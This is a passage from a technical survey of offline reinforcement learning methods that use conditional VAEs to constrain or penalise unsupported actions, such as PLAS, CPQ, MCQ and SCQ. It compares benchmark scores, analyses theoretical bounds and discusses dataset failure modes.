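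An optional layer like BCQ's perturbation network can also shift the decoded action. It helps most where the recorded behaviour is mediocre and the critic extrapolates well. On Walker2d medium, the score rose from 44.6 without the layer to 66.9 with shifts of up to 0.1, but was only 39.2 with shifts of up to 0.5. On Hopper medium, the score rose only from 32.9 to 35.5 with shifts of up to 0.05, and it fell to 2.1 with shifts of up to 0.5. Scores on the medium-expert and medium-replay datasets mostly did not improve.

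Zhou and colleagues also compared the critics' Q-values with actual returns on Walker2d medium-expert. PLAS's estimates had consistently low error and no strong bias, while BEAR's were much too high and BRAC's much too low.

The real-robot test of PLAS used an arm with a touch sensor in its gripper. The robot had to slide along the edge of a cloth, fixed at one corner, without losing its hold. The dataset was small and mostly poor, with about 7,000 steps from an earlier online training run and about 300 from five expert episodes. Behaviour cloning and BCQ both failed, and ordinary TD3 did even worse. BEAR started reasonably but soon declined, while PLAS finished close to the expert. This is only one task, with two-dimensional actions, but support constraints are meant for datasets like this one, which mix many poor actions with a few good ones.

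### Comparing the constraints

Scores from different papers are comparable only if the datasets match, and D4RL's datasets have changed between releases. On Walker2d medium, behaviour cloning scores 6.6 in the original release and 75.3 in version 2. Zhou and colleagues also discovered that the Hopper "medium-expert" data in the original release were in fact medium-replay and expert data. When they built the correct dataset, BCQ scored 62.7 instead of 110.9 and BRAC 69.6 instead of 0.8, while PLAS scored 111.0 on both.

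The papers on PLAS, TD3-CVAE and BRAC+ compare their methods with scores from the original release. Without the mislabelled dataset, the averages are:

| Method | Random (3 datasets) | Medium (3) | Medium-replay (3) | Medium-expert (2) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 5.9 | 49.4 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 34.0 |
| BEAR | 14.6 | 51.0 | 30.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| PLAS, without the extra layer | 13.1 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 93.1 | 40.4 |
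| TD3-CVAE | 15.3 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 85.5 | 44.7 |
| BRAC+ | 14.7 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 90.8 | 50.5 |

BRAC+ has the highest average, almost entirely because of medium-replay data, where its score on Hopper varied by 22 points between seeds. It also has the most parts, with three VAEs, a fixed entropy, a slope penalty and a divergence limit that differs between datasets. TD3-CVAE used the same two weights on every dataset, so its score is a better guide to performance on a new one. PLAS does best on medium-expert data, which contain good actions to select, and worst on medium data, where improvement may require actions outside the data's support.

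SPOT needs a separate comparison because its scores are for version 2 of the datasets. Wu and colleagues reran PLAS on the same version of AntMaze, where it averaged 27.4 against SPOT's 59.9, with very large differences between seeds. SPOT has the strongest results for anyone who can test policies in a simulator or plans to continue training online. Without a simulator, SPOT is hard to tune because it is sensitive to $\lambda$. PLAS is easier to set up, since its default limit suited most datasets.

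BEAR's main advantage is that it works with any model that generates samples, even one without a usable density. But it is slow, taking 12.5 hours for a million training steps on the same hardware where SPOT took about 3.4 hours and PLAS took 3.1. Wu and colleagues also found BEAR so unstable that they left its failed runs out of their plots.

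## Lowering the value of unsupported actions

The constraints described so far restrict the actor. Pessimistic value regularisation instead trains the critic to give unsupported actions low values, so that even an unconstrained actor tends to avoid them. CQL, the best-known method of this kind, lowers the values of the actor's proposed actions and raises those of recorded actions, but it can also penalise proposed actions that the data support well. A conditional VAE can make the penalty more selective, either by scoring how unfamiliar a proposed action is or by generating plausible actions to compare it with.

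### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) introduced CPQ for tasks with a safety limit. Each step has a cost $c$ as well as a reward, and the policy must maximise its return while keeping its expected discounted cost below a limit $l$. A cost critic $Q_c$ estimates future costs the same way the reward critic $Q_r$ estimates future rewards.

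The obvious approach is to combine the cost limit with a policy constraint, but the two can conflict. If half the data come from an unsafe policy, a policy that matches the data will often be unsafe too. Discarding the unsafe half removes the conflict, but it also removes the transitions with the highest rewards. CPQ therefore has no policy constraint and treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe:

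1. Fit a CVAE to the recorded actions before policy training begins.
2. In each recorded state, sample several actions from the actor and encode them. Flag an action if its latent distribution is far from the prior, that is, if $\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|a,s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\ge d$.
3. Train the cost critic on the recorded costs while raising its estimates for the flagged actions, whose distribution is $\nu$:

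$$\min_{Q_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-c-\gamma Q_c(s',a')\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

4. Train the reward critic towards a target that counts the next action only if its estimated cost is within the limit:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(s',a')\le l\big]\,Q_r(s',a')$$

5. Train the actor to maximise $\mathbb{1}[Q_c(s,a)\le l]\,Q_r(s,a)$.

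The weight $\alpha$ adjusts automatically and stops rising once the estimated cost of the flagged actions exceeds $1.5\,l$. An unsafe or unfamiliar next action then contributes zero to the target. This is pessimistic only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. In a task with negative rewards, zero could exceed the value of every safe action, and the rule would make unfamiliar actions attractive.

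Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ raises the cost of every flagged action above the limit. The increase is proportional to $\nu/\pi_\beta$, so the proof assumes that the behaviour policy gives each flagged action some probability. It therefore covers rare actions but not those with zero probability, which are the main concern. The raised costs can also spread to supported actions near the edge of the data. In preliminary experiments, an actor that traded reward against these distorted costs did not work well, so CPQ uses the cost critic only as an on-off test.

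The experiments used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with torque as the cost and a limit of 30. Each dataset held two million transitions, half from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe policy with high rewards. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than versions of BCQ and BEAR with an added cost penalty. BEAR performed poorly because its penalty weights for cost and divergence rose in turn and outweighed the reward. CPQ's costs were sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the latent test sometimes flagging actions that the data supported.

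### MCQ: a target from generated actions

In *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue that a fitted behaviour model isn't a reliable test of whether an action is supported, because the model may itself generate unsupported actions. Their method, MCQ, avoids such a test and gives every action that the actor proposes a target based on the best of several actions generated by the behaviour model.

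The theory starts from an operator for small problems with a known behaviour policy. It applies $\mathcal{T}_2$ and then $\mathcal{T}_1$:

$$\mathcal{T}_2Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]&\text{if }\pi_\beta(a|s)>0\\ r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q(s,a)\big]&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{T}_1Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}Q(s,a)&\text{if }\pi_\beta(a|s)>0\\ \max_{a'\,:\,\pi_\beta(a'|s)>0}Q(s,a')-\delta&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

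The definition of $\mathcal{T}_2$ given here includes Lyu and colleagues' February 2024 correction. Its second line has no effect on the result, because $\mathcal{T}_1$ overwrites the value of every unsupported action. Supported actions get an ordinary Bellman target, while each unsupported action gets the value of the best supported action in the same state, minus a small margin $\delta$. Applying the two operators repeatedly converges to the values of the best policy that stays within the support.

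The example from the first section shows why this is "mild". One recorded action had a value of 10, and the critic rated an unseen action at 12 although its true value was 5. MCQ lowers the estimate of 12 to just under 10. That is still nearly twice the true value, but the unseen action no longer looks better than the recorded one. CQL would lower the estimate further, which is safer if the action is bad but worse if it is good.

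With continuous actions and an unknown behaviour policy, MCQ replaces the maximum over supported actions with the best of $N=10$ samples from a CVAE:

$$y'=\min_{j=1,2}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_N\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\Big[\max_i Q_j(s,a_i)\Big]$$

The rest of the algorithm is SAC, an actor-critic method that also rewards random behaviour through an entropy term with weight $\alpha$. Each critic minimises

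$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\big]$$

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\min_{j=1,2}Q'_j(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')$$

The second term covers the current and next states of each transition. The unconstrained actor maximises $\min_j Q_j(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$. As Chen and colleagues note, MCQ needs the VAE only to estimate the behaviour policy, so another generator could replace it. Lyu and colleagues suggest a conditional generative adversarial network for data with many modes.

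The second term also affects supported actions, because it applies to every action the actor proposes. Suppose the actor proposes a recorded action with a Bellman target of 12, and the best of the ten samples has a value of 10. If both terms act on this action equally often, the critic settles at $12\lambda+10(1-\lambda)$, which is 11.9 for $\lambda=0.95$ but 10.6 for $\lambda=0.3$. This lower value is then used in the targets of earlier states.

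### How much overestimation the bound allows

Lyu and colleagues state that "no erroneous overestimation will occur" when the CVAE fits well. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the CVAE and the behaviour policy. This distance is the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of actions. For $\epsilon<1/2$, the proposition is

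$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i Q(s,a_i)\Big]\;\le\;\max_{a\,:\,\pi_\beta(a|s)>0}Q(s,a)+\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N\big)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof splits the samples into two cases. If all $N$ are supported, their best value can't exceed the supported maximum. If at least one is unsupported, the proof assumes the highest value possible, $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, that value is 100:

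| Model error $\epsilon$ | Permitted excess, $N=1$ | Permitted excess, $N=10$ | $N=10$, with $\epsilon$ in place of $2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 65 | 40 |

The last column gives a tighter version of the same bound. By the definition of total variation, the CVAE can place at most $\epsilon$ of its probability outside the support, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Even this tighter bound allows an excess of 40 on a scale that ends at 100 when $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The steering example suggests that errors of this size are realistic. A decoder with a steepness of 8 produced an action that matched neither driver in 8 per cent of samples, so its $\epsilon$ is at least 0.08.

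The proof also assumes that the critic never assigns an action a value above 100, but extrapolation error can break this assumption. If the behaviour policy adds normal noise to its actions, every action has some density and is technically supported. The bound then holds trivially and gives no protection against actions missing from the dataset.

In practice MCQ does better than its worst-case bound. The bound depends strongly on $N$, but scores on HalfCheetah medium and Hopper medium-replay barely changed over a wide range of $N$. The unsupported actions sampled from the CVAE were probably close enough to recorded actions for the critic to estimate their values reasonably well.

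### Benchmark results and a rerun

Lyu and colleagues tested MCQ on 15 D4RL datasets with four seeds. It averaged 79.2, compared with 68.9 for IQL, 67.6 for TD3+BC and 67.3 for CQL. However, Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, could not reproduce these scores. They ran the official code with ten seeds and obtained an average of 70.0. The table gives averages over the three robots:

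| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Expert | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 5.0 | 59.3 | 53.4 | 103.3 | 101.7 | 64.5 |
| CQL | 10.2 | 57.8 | 72.0 | 96.4 | 100.4 | 67.3 |
| TD3+BC | 7.0 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 99.6 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| IQL | 8.8 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 95.9 | 104.8 | 68.9 |
| MCQ, as published | 25.8 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 104.3 | 104.9 | 79.2 |
| MCQ, rerun by Shimizu and colleagues | 14.7 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 70.0 |

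In the published scores, MCQ's advantage comes mainly from the random, medium and medium-replay data. BCQ uses the same kind of generator but restricts the actor to its samples. It matches MCQ only where the data include expert actions, which is consistent with the idea that letting the actor leave the recorded actions helps when the data are mediocre. Most of MCQ's advantage disappears in the rerun. Shimizu and colleagues list 70.4 for CQL and 68.4 for IQL in their own comparison, so MCQ is level with both.

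Tuning may account for part of the gap. Lyu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset from seven values. They recommend at least 0.7, but five of their fifteen settings are lower, down to 0.3 for Walker2d expert. They explain that narrow datasets need a smaller $\lambda$ because more of the actor's proposals are unsupported there. But in their ablations on HalfCheetah medium and Hopper medium-replay, lowering $\lambda$ reduced the score significantly, and the value estimates collapsed at 0.5 and 0.3.

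The base algorithm matters less. MCQ averaged 68.4 on the twelve non-expert datasets with TD3 and 72.8 with SAC. It also trained faster than CQL, taking 30 seconds per thousand steps compared with 38 for CQL.

Outside the robot tasks, MCQ's results vary widely. On four simple two-dimensional mazes, MCQ averaged 102.2 and the next best method, IQL, averaged 43.7, although MCQ's scores on one maze had a standard deviation of 38 points. On eight datasets for the simulated hand, MCQ averaged only 15.4, close to BCQ's 14.2 and IQL's 13.8. On most AntMaze tasks, Shimizu and colleagues got a score of 0 with MCQ, even after tuning.

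The mild penalty does seem to help when training continues online. Lyu and colleagues trained agents offline on random or medium-replay data, then gave each one another 100,000 steps in the simulator. MCQ outperformed CQL, TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC, which was designed for this setting, on all six datasets. If a critic has learned very low values for unfamiliar actions, those values must rise before the agent will try them.

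### SCQ: penalising only distant actions

Strategically Conservative Q-learning (SCQ), by Shimizu and colleagues, again flags unsupported actions. It is based on the observation that neural networks interpolate better than they extrapolate. The critic's estimates may therefore be good enough for actions close to recorded ones, so that only distant actions need a penalty.

In principle, SCQ flags an action if it is at least $\delta$ away from every action recorded in the same state. Searching the dataset at every step would be slow, so SCQ uses the CVAE's reconstruction error as a substitute, the same quantity that TD3-CVAE subtracts from the reward. It flags $a$ if

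$$\|a-f(s,a)\|\ge\delta,\qquad \delta=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\|a-f(s,a)\|\big]$$

where $f$ encodes and decodes the action. The critic then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\hat\pi_{\text{ood}}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q'(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat\pi_{\text{ood}}$ is the actor restricted to flagged actions. Whereas MCQ pulls the value of a proposed action towards a finite target, this penalty has no floor, so a large $\alpha$ can push a flagged action's value far below its true one.

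The threshold is the average error on the dataset, so many recorded actions must exceed it. If the errors in Hopper's three torques were independent and normal with equal variance, 47 per cent of recorded actions would count as out-of-distribution. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that the CVAE may misclassify supported actions. The Bellman term partly corrects the lowered values of actions in the dataset, but SCQ is less selective than its description suggests because it misclassifies so many of them.

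They also prove that, with a suitable $\alpha$, SCQ's estimates exceed the true values by at most $\varepsilon$ and are less pessimistic than CQL's. The proof covers linear decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It assumes that the critic's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every unflagged action, but getting a network to interpolate that accurately near the data is the hard part of the problem.

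SCQ averaged 80.3 on the 15 robot datasets over ten seeds, compared with 78.0 for SAC-RND, which penalises unfamiliar actions using random network distillation. On six AntMaze tasks it averaged 79.2, and the next best method averaged 67.2. The penalty is essential on some data. In an ablation without it, the score on HalfCheetah medium-expert fell from 98.8 to 13.4.

On AntMaze the penalty contributed much less. SCQ adds a cloning term to the actor there, and with this term but no penalty it averaged 64.8 on the four medium and large mazes, compared with 71.9 for the full method and 49.1 for IQL. Most of the lead over IQL therefore came from other parts of the algorithm, and in one maze the version without the penalty scored slightly higher than the full method.

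### When the scores fail to separate actions

CPQ and SCQ both assume that a CVAE gives unsupported actions worse scores than supported ones. The two drivers, who steered −0.8 and +0.8 around an obstacle, provide a simple test. Take the decoder with a steepness of 8 and a KL weight of 0.25. Suppose the encoder maps the recorded actions to means of −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and interpolates between them. It then maps the collision, a steering angle of 0, to a mean of 0:

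| Score | Recorded action (+0.8) | Collision (0) | Does it expose the collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance, as in CPQ | 0.82 | 0.32 | No, the collision looks more familiar |
| Squared reconstruction error, decoding the mean of $z$ | 0 | 0 | No |
| Squared reconstruction error, decoding a random draw of $z$ | 0.05 | 0.57 | Yes |
| ELBO | −0.91 | −2.49 | Yes |

The latent distance fails because the encoder has to move recorded actions away from the centre of the prior to tell them apart, so the actions between them end up at the centre. No threshold $d$ can flag the collision without also flagging the recorded actions. Reconstruction error can catch or miss the collision with the same trained model, depending on whether the implementation decodes the encoder's mean or a random draw. A random draw near zero usually lands on one side of the steep ramp and decodes to one of the drivers'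 actions, and the resulting large error exposes the collision.

Latent distance also penalises rare actions. If $z$ reliably identifies an action that makes up 5 per cent of the data in some state, the KL term for that action is at least $\ln(1/0.05)\approx 3.0$ nats. For an action that makes up 95 per cent, the minimum is 0.05 nats. A threshold of 2 nats would therefore flag the rarer action even if the data contained many examples of it. This may cause some of the false alarms in CPQ.

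A poorly chosen KL weight can make either score useless. Too large a weight can cause posterior collapse, after which every action has a latent distance of zero and CPQ flags nothing. Reconstruction error still works after collapse if the data form one cluster, but if they form two, it favours the action that causes the collision, as with TD3-CVAE. If the weight is very small, the network can learn to copy its input, because the latent usually has twice as many coordinates as the action. Reconstruction error may then be almost as low for unfamiliar actions as for recorded ones.

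Reconstruction error still compares well with other simple scores on easier data. In a one-dimensional navigation task in *Beyond Penalization* (2026), the CVAE's reconstruction error separated unfamiliar actions from familiar ones better than two other baselines did. The paper nevertheless describes the CVAE's limited ability to model several modes as a fundamental weakness and proposes using a diffusion model's reconstruction error instead.

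### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

The ELBO did best in the steering example, but research on images gives reasons for caution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. VAEs and two other kinds of model gave the house numbers higher likelihood than the photographs they had trained on.

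Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, was trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on SVHN. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, and each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of SVHN. The effect was present throughout training, and averaging five models did not remove it. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

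Nalisnick and colleagues explain this with a second-order approximation. If the unfamiliar data $q$ and the training data $p^*$ have the same mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\frac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[H\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big]$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of each dataset and $H$ is the curvature of the model's log-density at the mean. If the log-density curves downwards in every direction, data with less variance get a higher average likelihood. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but smaller variance. As the formula predicts, turning images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

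The effect is smaller for actions than for images because actions have far fewer dimensions. Under a standard normal distribution in $n$ dimensions, the log-density at the centre is on average $n/2$ nats higher than at a random draw. The difference is 1.5 nats for Hopper's three torques, 12 for a 24-dimensional action and 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image. A high density at the centre is also harmless if the recorded actions form one cluster, because other recorded actions surround the central one. It becomes dangerous when the centre lies in a gap between recorded actions that the model has smoothed over, as it would for the two drivers after posterior collapse.

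Later work confirmed the finding but disagreed about its cause. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reports the same reversal on two pairs of datasets for PixelCNN, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the reversal occurs particularly when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data.

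Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihood of unfamiliar inputs to the prior. A single normal distribution may not suit data that fall into several groups, and replacing it with a mixture lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar images on both pairs of datasets they tested. A mixture could also help with actions. If the prior had a separate component for each driver, few draws of $z$ would fall between components, and the decoder would no longer need a steep ramp.

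*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the model and changes the test. It checks whether the likelihood is typical of the training data, and flags unusually high values as well as low ones. This detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. The test is less suitable for actions, because it could flag an action at the centre of a single cluster, which is often the safest choice in the data.

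None of these remedies makes a score reliable for every kind of unfamiliar action, so a detector needs testing on the kinds that the actor is likely to propose. Midpoints between different actions recorded in similar states are a demanding test, provided they are unsupported. Errors on held-out recorded actions can set the threshold. If SCQ used the 99th percentile of these errors instead of the average, it would flag about 1 per cent of supported actions. Under the normal-error assumption for Hopper, that threshold would be roughly twice as high, so more unsupported actions would also go unpenalised.

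## Datasets on which action constraints fail

Even an accurate behaviour model can lead to a poor policy if the dataset contains few good actions, covers its states unevenly or includes false records. These failures can occur without any change in the environment, and each affects the value estimates or test scores differently.

### Rare good actions

BCQ often fails to sample an action that the behaviour policy takes 1 per cent of the time, however many examples of it the dataset contains. The chance of sampling it at least once is only 9.6 per cent with ten samples and 63 per cent with a hundred.

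The loss compounds when a task needs several such actions. Suppose an agent must take an action with 1 per cent probability in each of two consecutive states to earn a reward of 10, while a common action in the first state earns 2. The critic's targets for the first state depend on samples drawn in the second. With ten samples and no discounting, those targets average 0.96, so the critic ranks the first rare action below the common one. The policy then avoids the rare action even when it appears among the samples. With a hundred samples, the targets average 6.3 and the critic ranks the actions correctly. Raising $n$ only at test time would not help, because the critic has already learned the wrong ranking.

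The CVAE may also fail to learn the rare action. With a KL weight of 0.25 and a one-dimensional action, a model that perfectly separates two equally common actions can have a lower loss than a collapsed model only if the actions are more than 0.83 apart. If one action makes up only 1 per cent of the data, they must be more than 1.19 apart.

The usual symptom is a score close to behaviour cloning's, which improves with a larger $n$ in both training and testing. If it doesn't improve, the next thing to check is whether the decoder can produce the rare action at all. PLAS and SPOT avoid the sampling problem because their actors follow the critic's gradient, but they also depend on the fitted model.

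### Familiar actions in rarely visited states

An action constraint restricts the policy according to how often each action occurs in a given state, regardless of how often the state itself occurs. If a state appears once in a million transitions, its only recorded action has a conditional frequency of 100 per cent, so the constraint permits it. The critic learns that action's value from a single outcome, and the constraint does not stop the policy from acting on any error in that estimate.

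Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, built two small decision processes to expose this weakness. In a ten-step "combination lock", BCQL and the tabular form of BEAR relied on values from rarely visited states and performed badly. SPIBB, which copies the behaviour policy wherever data are scarce, fails on the two-step process. Copying is safe when the behaviour policy is known, but an estimate of that policy from a few records is also unreliable. Success rates there fell as the dataset grew, because rare events began to appear in it. They recovered only when the dataset was very large.

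A similar case is easy to calculate. Suppose half the recorded episodes take a safe exit that pays 0.5. The other half enter a maze with ten junctions, where the behaviour policy tosses a coin to go left or right. The maze has 1,024 endings, and each pays 1 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise nothing. The true value of every path is therefore 0.1, and the best policy takes the exit. BCQL enters the maze whenever the recorded average at some ending exceeds 0.5:

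| Recorded episodes | Average visits per ending | Chance that BCQL enters the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 40,000 | 20 | about 2% |

A threshold on action probabilities doesn't help, since the behaviour policy takes each action in the maze with probability one half. Each ending is rare because its probability is the product of ten such probabilities.

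Liu and colleagues therefore filter by the joint density of state and action, $\hat\mu(s,a)$, and set the value of poorly covered pairs to zero:

$$\zeta(s,a)=\mathbb{1}\big[\hat\mu(s,a)\ge b\big],\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\zeta(s',a')\,Q(s',a')$$

The final policy also maximises $\zeta(s,a)\,Q(s,a)$. For discrete states, the suggested value is $b=n_0/n$, where $n$ is the number of transitions and $n_0$ is the number of visits needed for a reliable estimate. With $n_0=10$ and 2,000 episodes, almost no ending in the maze passes the filter, so the policy takes the exit.

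As in CPQ, a value of zero is pessimistic only if values are never negative, so the user would first have to shift the rewards in a task where some are negative.

### What the filter guarantees

Earlier analyses of this kind of algorithm assumed that the data cover the states and actions of *every* possible policy to within a constant factor. Medical records, for example, may contain few or no examples of treatments that doctors expect to fail. Liu and colleagues need coverage only of a good policy. Suppose an optimal policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its (discounted) time on pairs with a density below $2b$. If the candidate value functions and policies can represent the filtered updates exactly, and the algorithm runs for long enough, the learned policy's value $v$ satisfies

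$$v^*-v\;\le\;O\left(C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+C\epsilon_\mu+\epsilon\right)\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3},\qquad C=\frac{U}{b}$$

with probability at least $1-3\delta$. Here $\mathcal{F}$ and $\Pi$ are the sets of candidate value functions and policies, $\epsilon_\mu$ is the error of the density estimate, $U$ is an upper limit on the density of any policy's states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. This form of the bound applies to the policy-iteration version of the method. The version that takes a maximum over actions has an extra error term.

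Lowering $b$ makes the filter more likely to admit a good policy, but it also increases $C$, which multiplies both the sampling error and the density error. The bound captures this trade-off but is too loose to show where to set $b$, because at $\gamma=0.99$ its last factor is a million times $V_{\max}$.

### Tests on CartPole and Hopper

Liu and colleagues tested their filter on CartPole, a simple task in which a cart must balance a pole. They divided the states into 10,000 bins and collected 10,000 transitions from a near-optimal policy that acted at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Their filter was the only method to beat both behaviour cloning and unfiltered Q-learning at every noise level, though SPIBB matched it in many settings. They reported each method's result at the best of a few thresholds, and the joint-density thresholds corresponded to roughly 1, 10 and 50 visits.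 Noisier data needed a lower threshold because random actions spread the same number of transitions over more state-action pairs.

For Hopper, they added a second VAE to BCQ. It models states alone, and the target becomes

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}(s')\ge P_2\big]\,M(s')$$

where $M(s')$ is the weighted maximum from BCQ's own target and $P_2$ is the second percentile of the ELBO over the recorded states. Reaching a state in the bottom 2 per cent therefore counts as the end of the episode. On 100,000 transitions from BCQ's imperfect-demonstrations setting, with five seeds, BCQ first learned a policy better than cloning and DDPG but then lost the improvement. The filtered version kept it, and did better than BCQ at each of three perturbation bounds.

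The main text describes the filter as the only difference from BCQ, but the appendix lists others. The filtered version leaves the perturbation network out of its targets, draws 100 actions instead of BCQ's usual 10, and adds noise to them. Some of the gain may come from these changes. The appendix also prints the ELBO as a loss to minimise, with a plus sign before both terms. Using that formula in the filter without changing its sign will make the filter keep the least familiar states instead of the most familiar.

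In this kind of failure, the score rises during training and later collapses, although the chosen actions stay close to recorded ones. Liu and colleagues suggest averaging $\zeta(s,\pi(s))$ over the dataset after training. A very low average means the filter is blocking most updates and $b$ should be lower.

### Random and exploratory data

BCQ averages only 5 or 6 on D4RL's random datasets, even though the support of random data includes nearly every action and a support constraint should therefore do little harm. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020), in *Offline Learning for Planning*, note that BCQ and BEAR can do worse on such data than ordinary deep Q-learning trained on the same batch. They suggest that the constraint leaves too little room for improvement.

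For BCQ, sampling offers a more specific explanation. The table gives the median distance from a target action at the centre of the range to the nearest of $n$ uniformly random actions, with each coordinate between −1 and 1:

| Action dimensions | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pendulum) | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 2 (two-joint arm) | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 3 (Hopper) | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 6 (HalfCheetah, Walker2d) | 0.97 | 0.66 |

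With six torques, even the best of ten sampled actions is usually far from the target action. A perturbation bound of 0.05 per torque can move that sample a distance of at most 0.12, while an actor trained directly on the critic's gradient can move across the whole action range. This is consistent with BCQ's success on random data in the pendulum and arm tasks and its low scores on the larger robots.

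A more puzzling failure appears in *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which studies policies for altered environments. One of its baselines was fitted Q-iteration, a method that repeatedly fits a Q-function to its own Bellman targets, built on BCQ. This baseline performed poorly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even in the unaltered environments, although SAC learned well from the same data. The datasets held a million transitions from trained policies that took random actions 50 per cent of the time on Pendulum and 30 per cent on HalfCheetah.

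Cui and colleagues offer a possible reason, which they did not test: BCQ keeps the agent close to the behaviour policy, and this conflicts with data that contain so many random actions. Other results count against this explanation:

- The same baseline reached the maximum score of 500 on Cartpole, where half the actions were also random.
- Pendulum has a one-dimensional action. Even if only half the samples are random, the nearest of ten has a median distance of at most 0.13 from a target well inside the range.
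- Fujimoto and colleagues' imperfect demonstrations also contained 30 per cent random actions, and BCQ learned well from them on HalfCheetah.

The algorithm that produced the data may also matter. On Pendulum, Cui and colleagues found that a version of SAC without a separate state-value network was stable on data from a SAC policy but fluctuated widely on data from a TD3 policy. The Pendulum and HalfCheetah data both came from TD3 policies, and the Cartpole data from SAC. But this can't be the whole explanation either, since the baseline did not fail in the same way on two other tasks with TD3 data. Retraining the baseline with several values of $n$ and $\Phi$ would directly test whether the constraint is too tight, because loosening it should then raise the score.

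### Narrow and conservative logs

Operators of factories and power systems rarely experiment, so their logs mostly show a few cautious policies. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) built the *NeoRL* benchmark to imitate such logs. They trained agents online, kept policies that reached about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the expert's return (labelled low, medium and high), and recorded between 99 and 9,999 episodes at each level. They chose each method's settings by testing in the simulator.

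The table counts the datasets on which each method beat behaviour cloning:

| Domain | Datasets | BCQ | PLAS | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Hopper | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Walker2d | 9 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Industrial control | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Stock trading | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Energy storage in buildings | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| **All** | **51** | **23** | **28** | **43** |

Both VAE methods performed about as well as cloning overall. BCQ compared best on the low-quality datasets, where it beat cloning on 11 of 17. At each of the other quality levels, it beat cloning on only 6 of 17. But Qin and colleagues' version of BCQ may be weaker than the original. On D4RL's Hopper medium data, it had a return of 1,020, compared with 1,752 in the published results.

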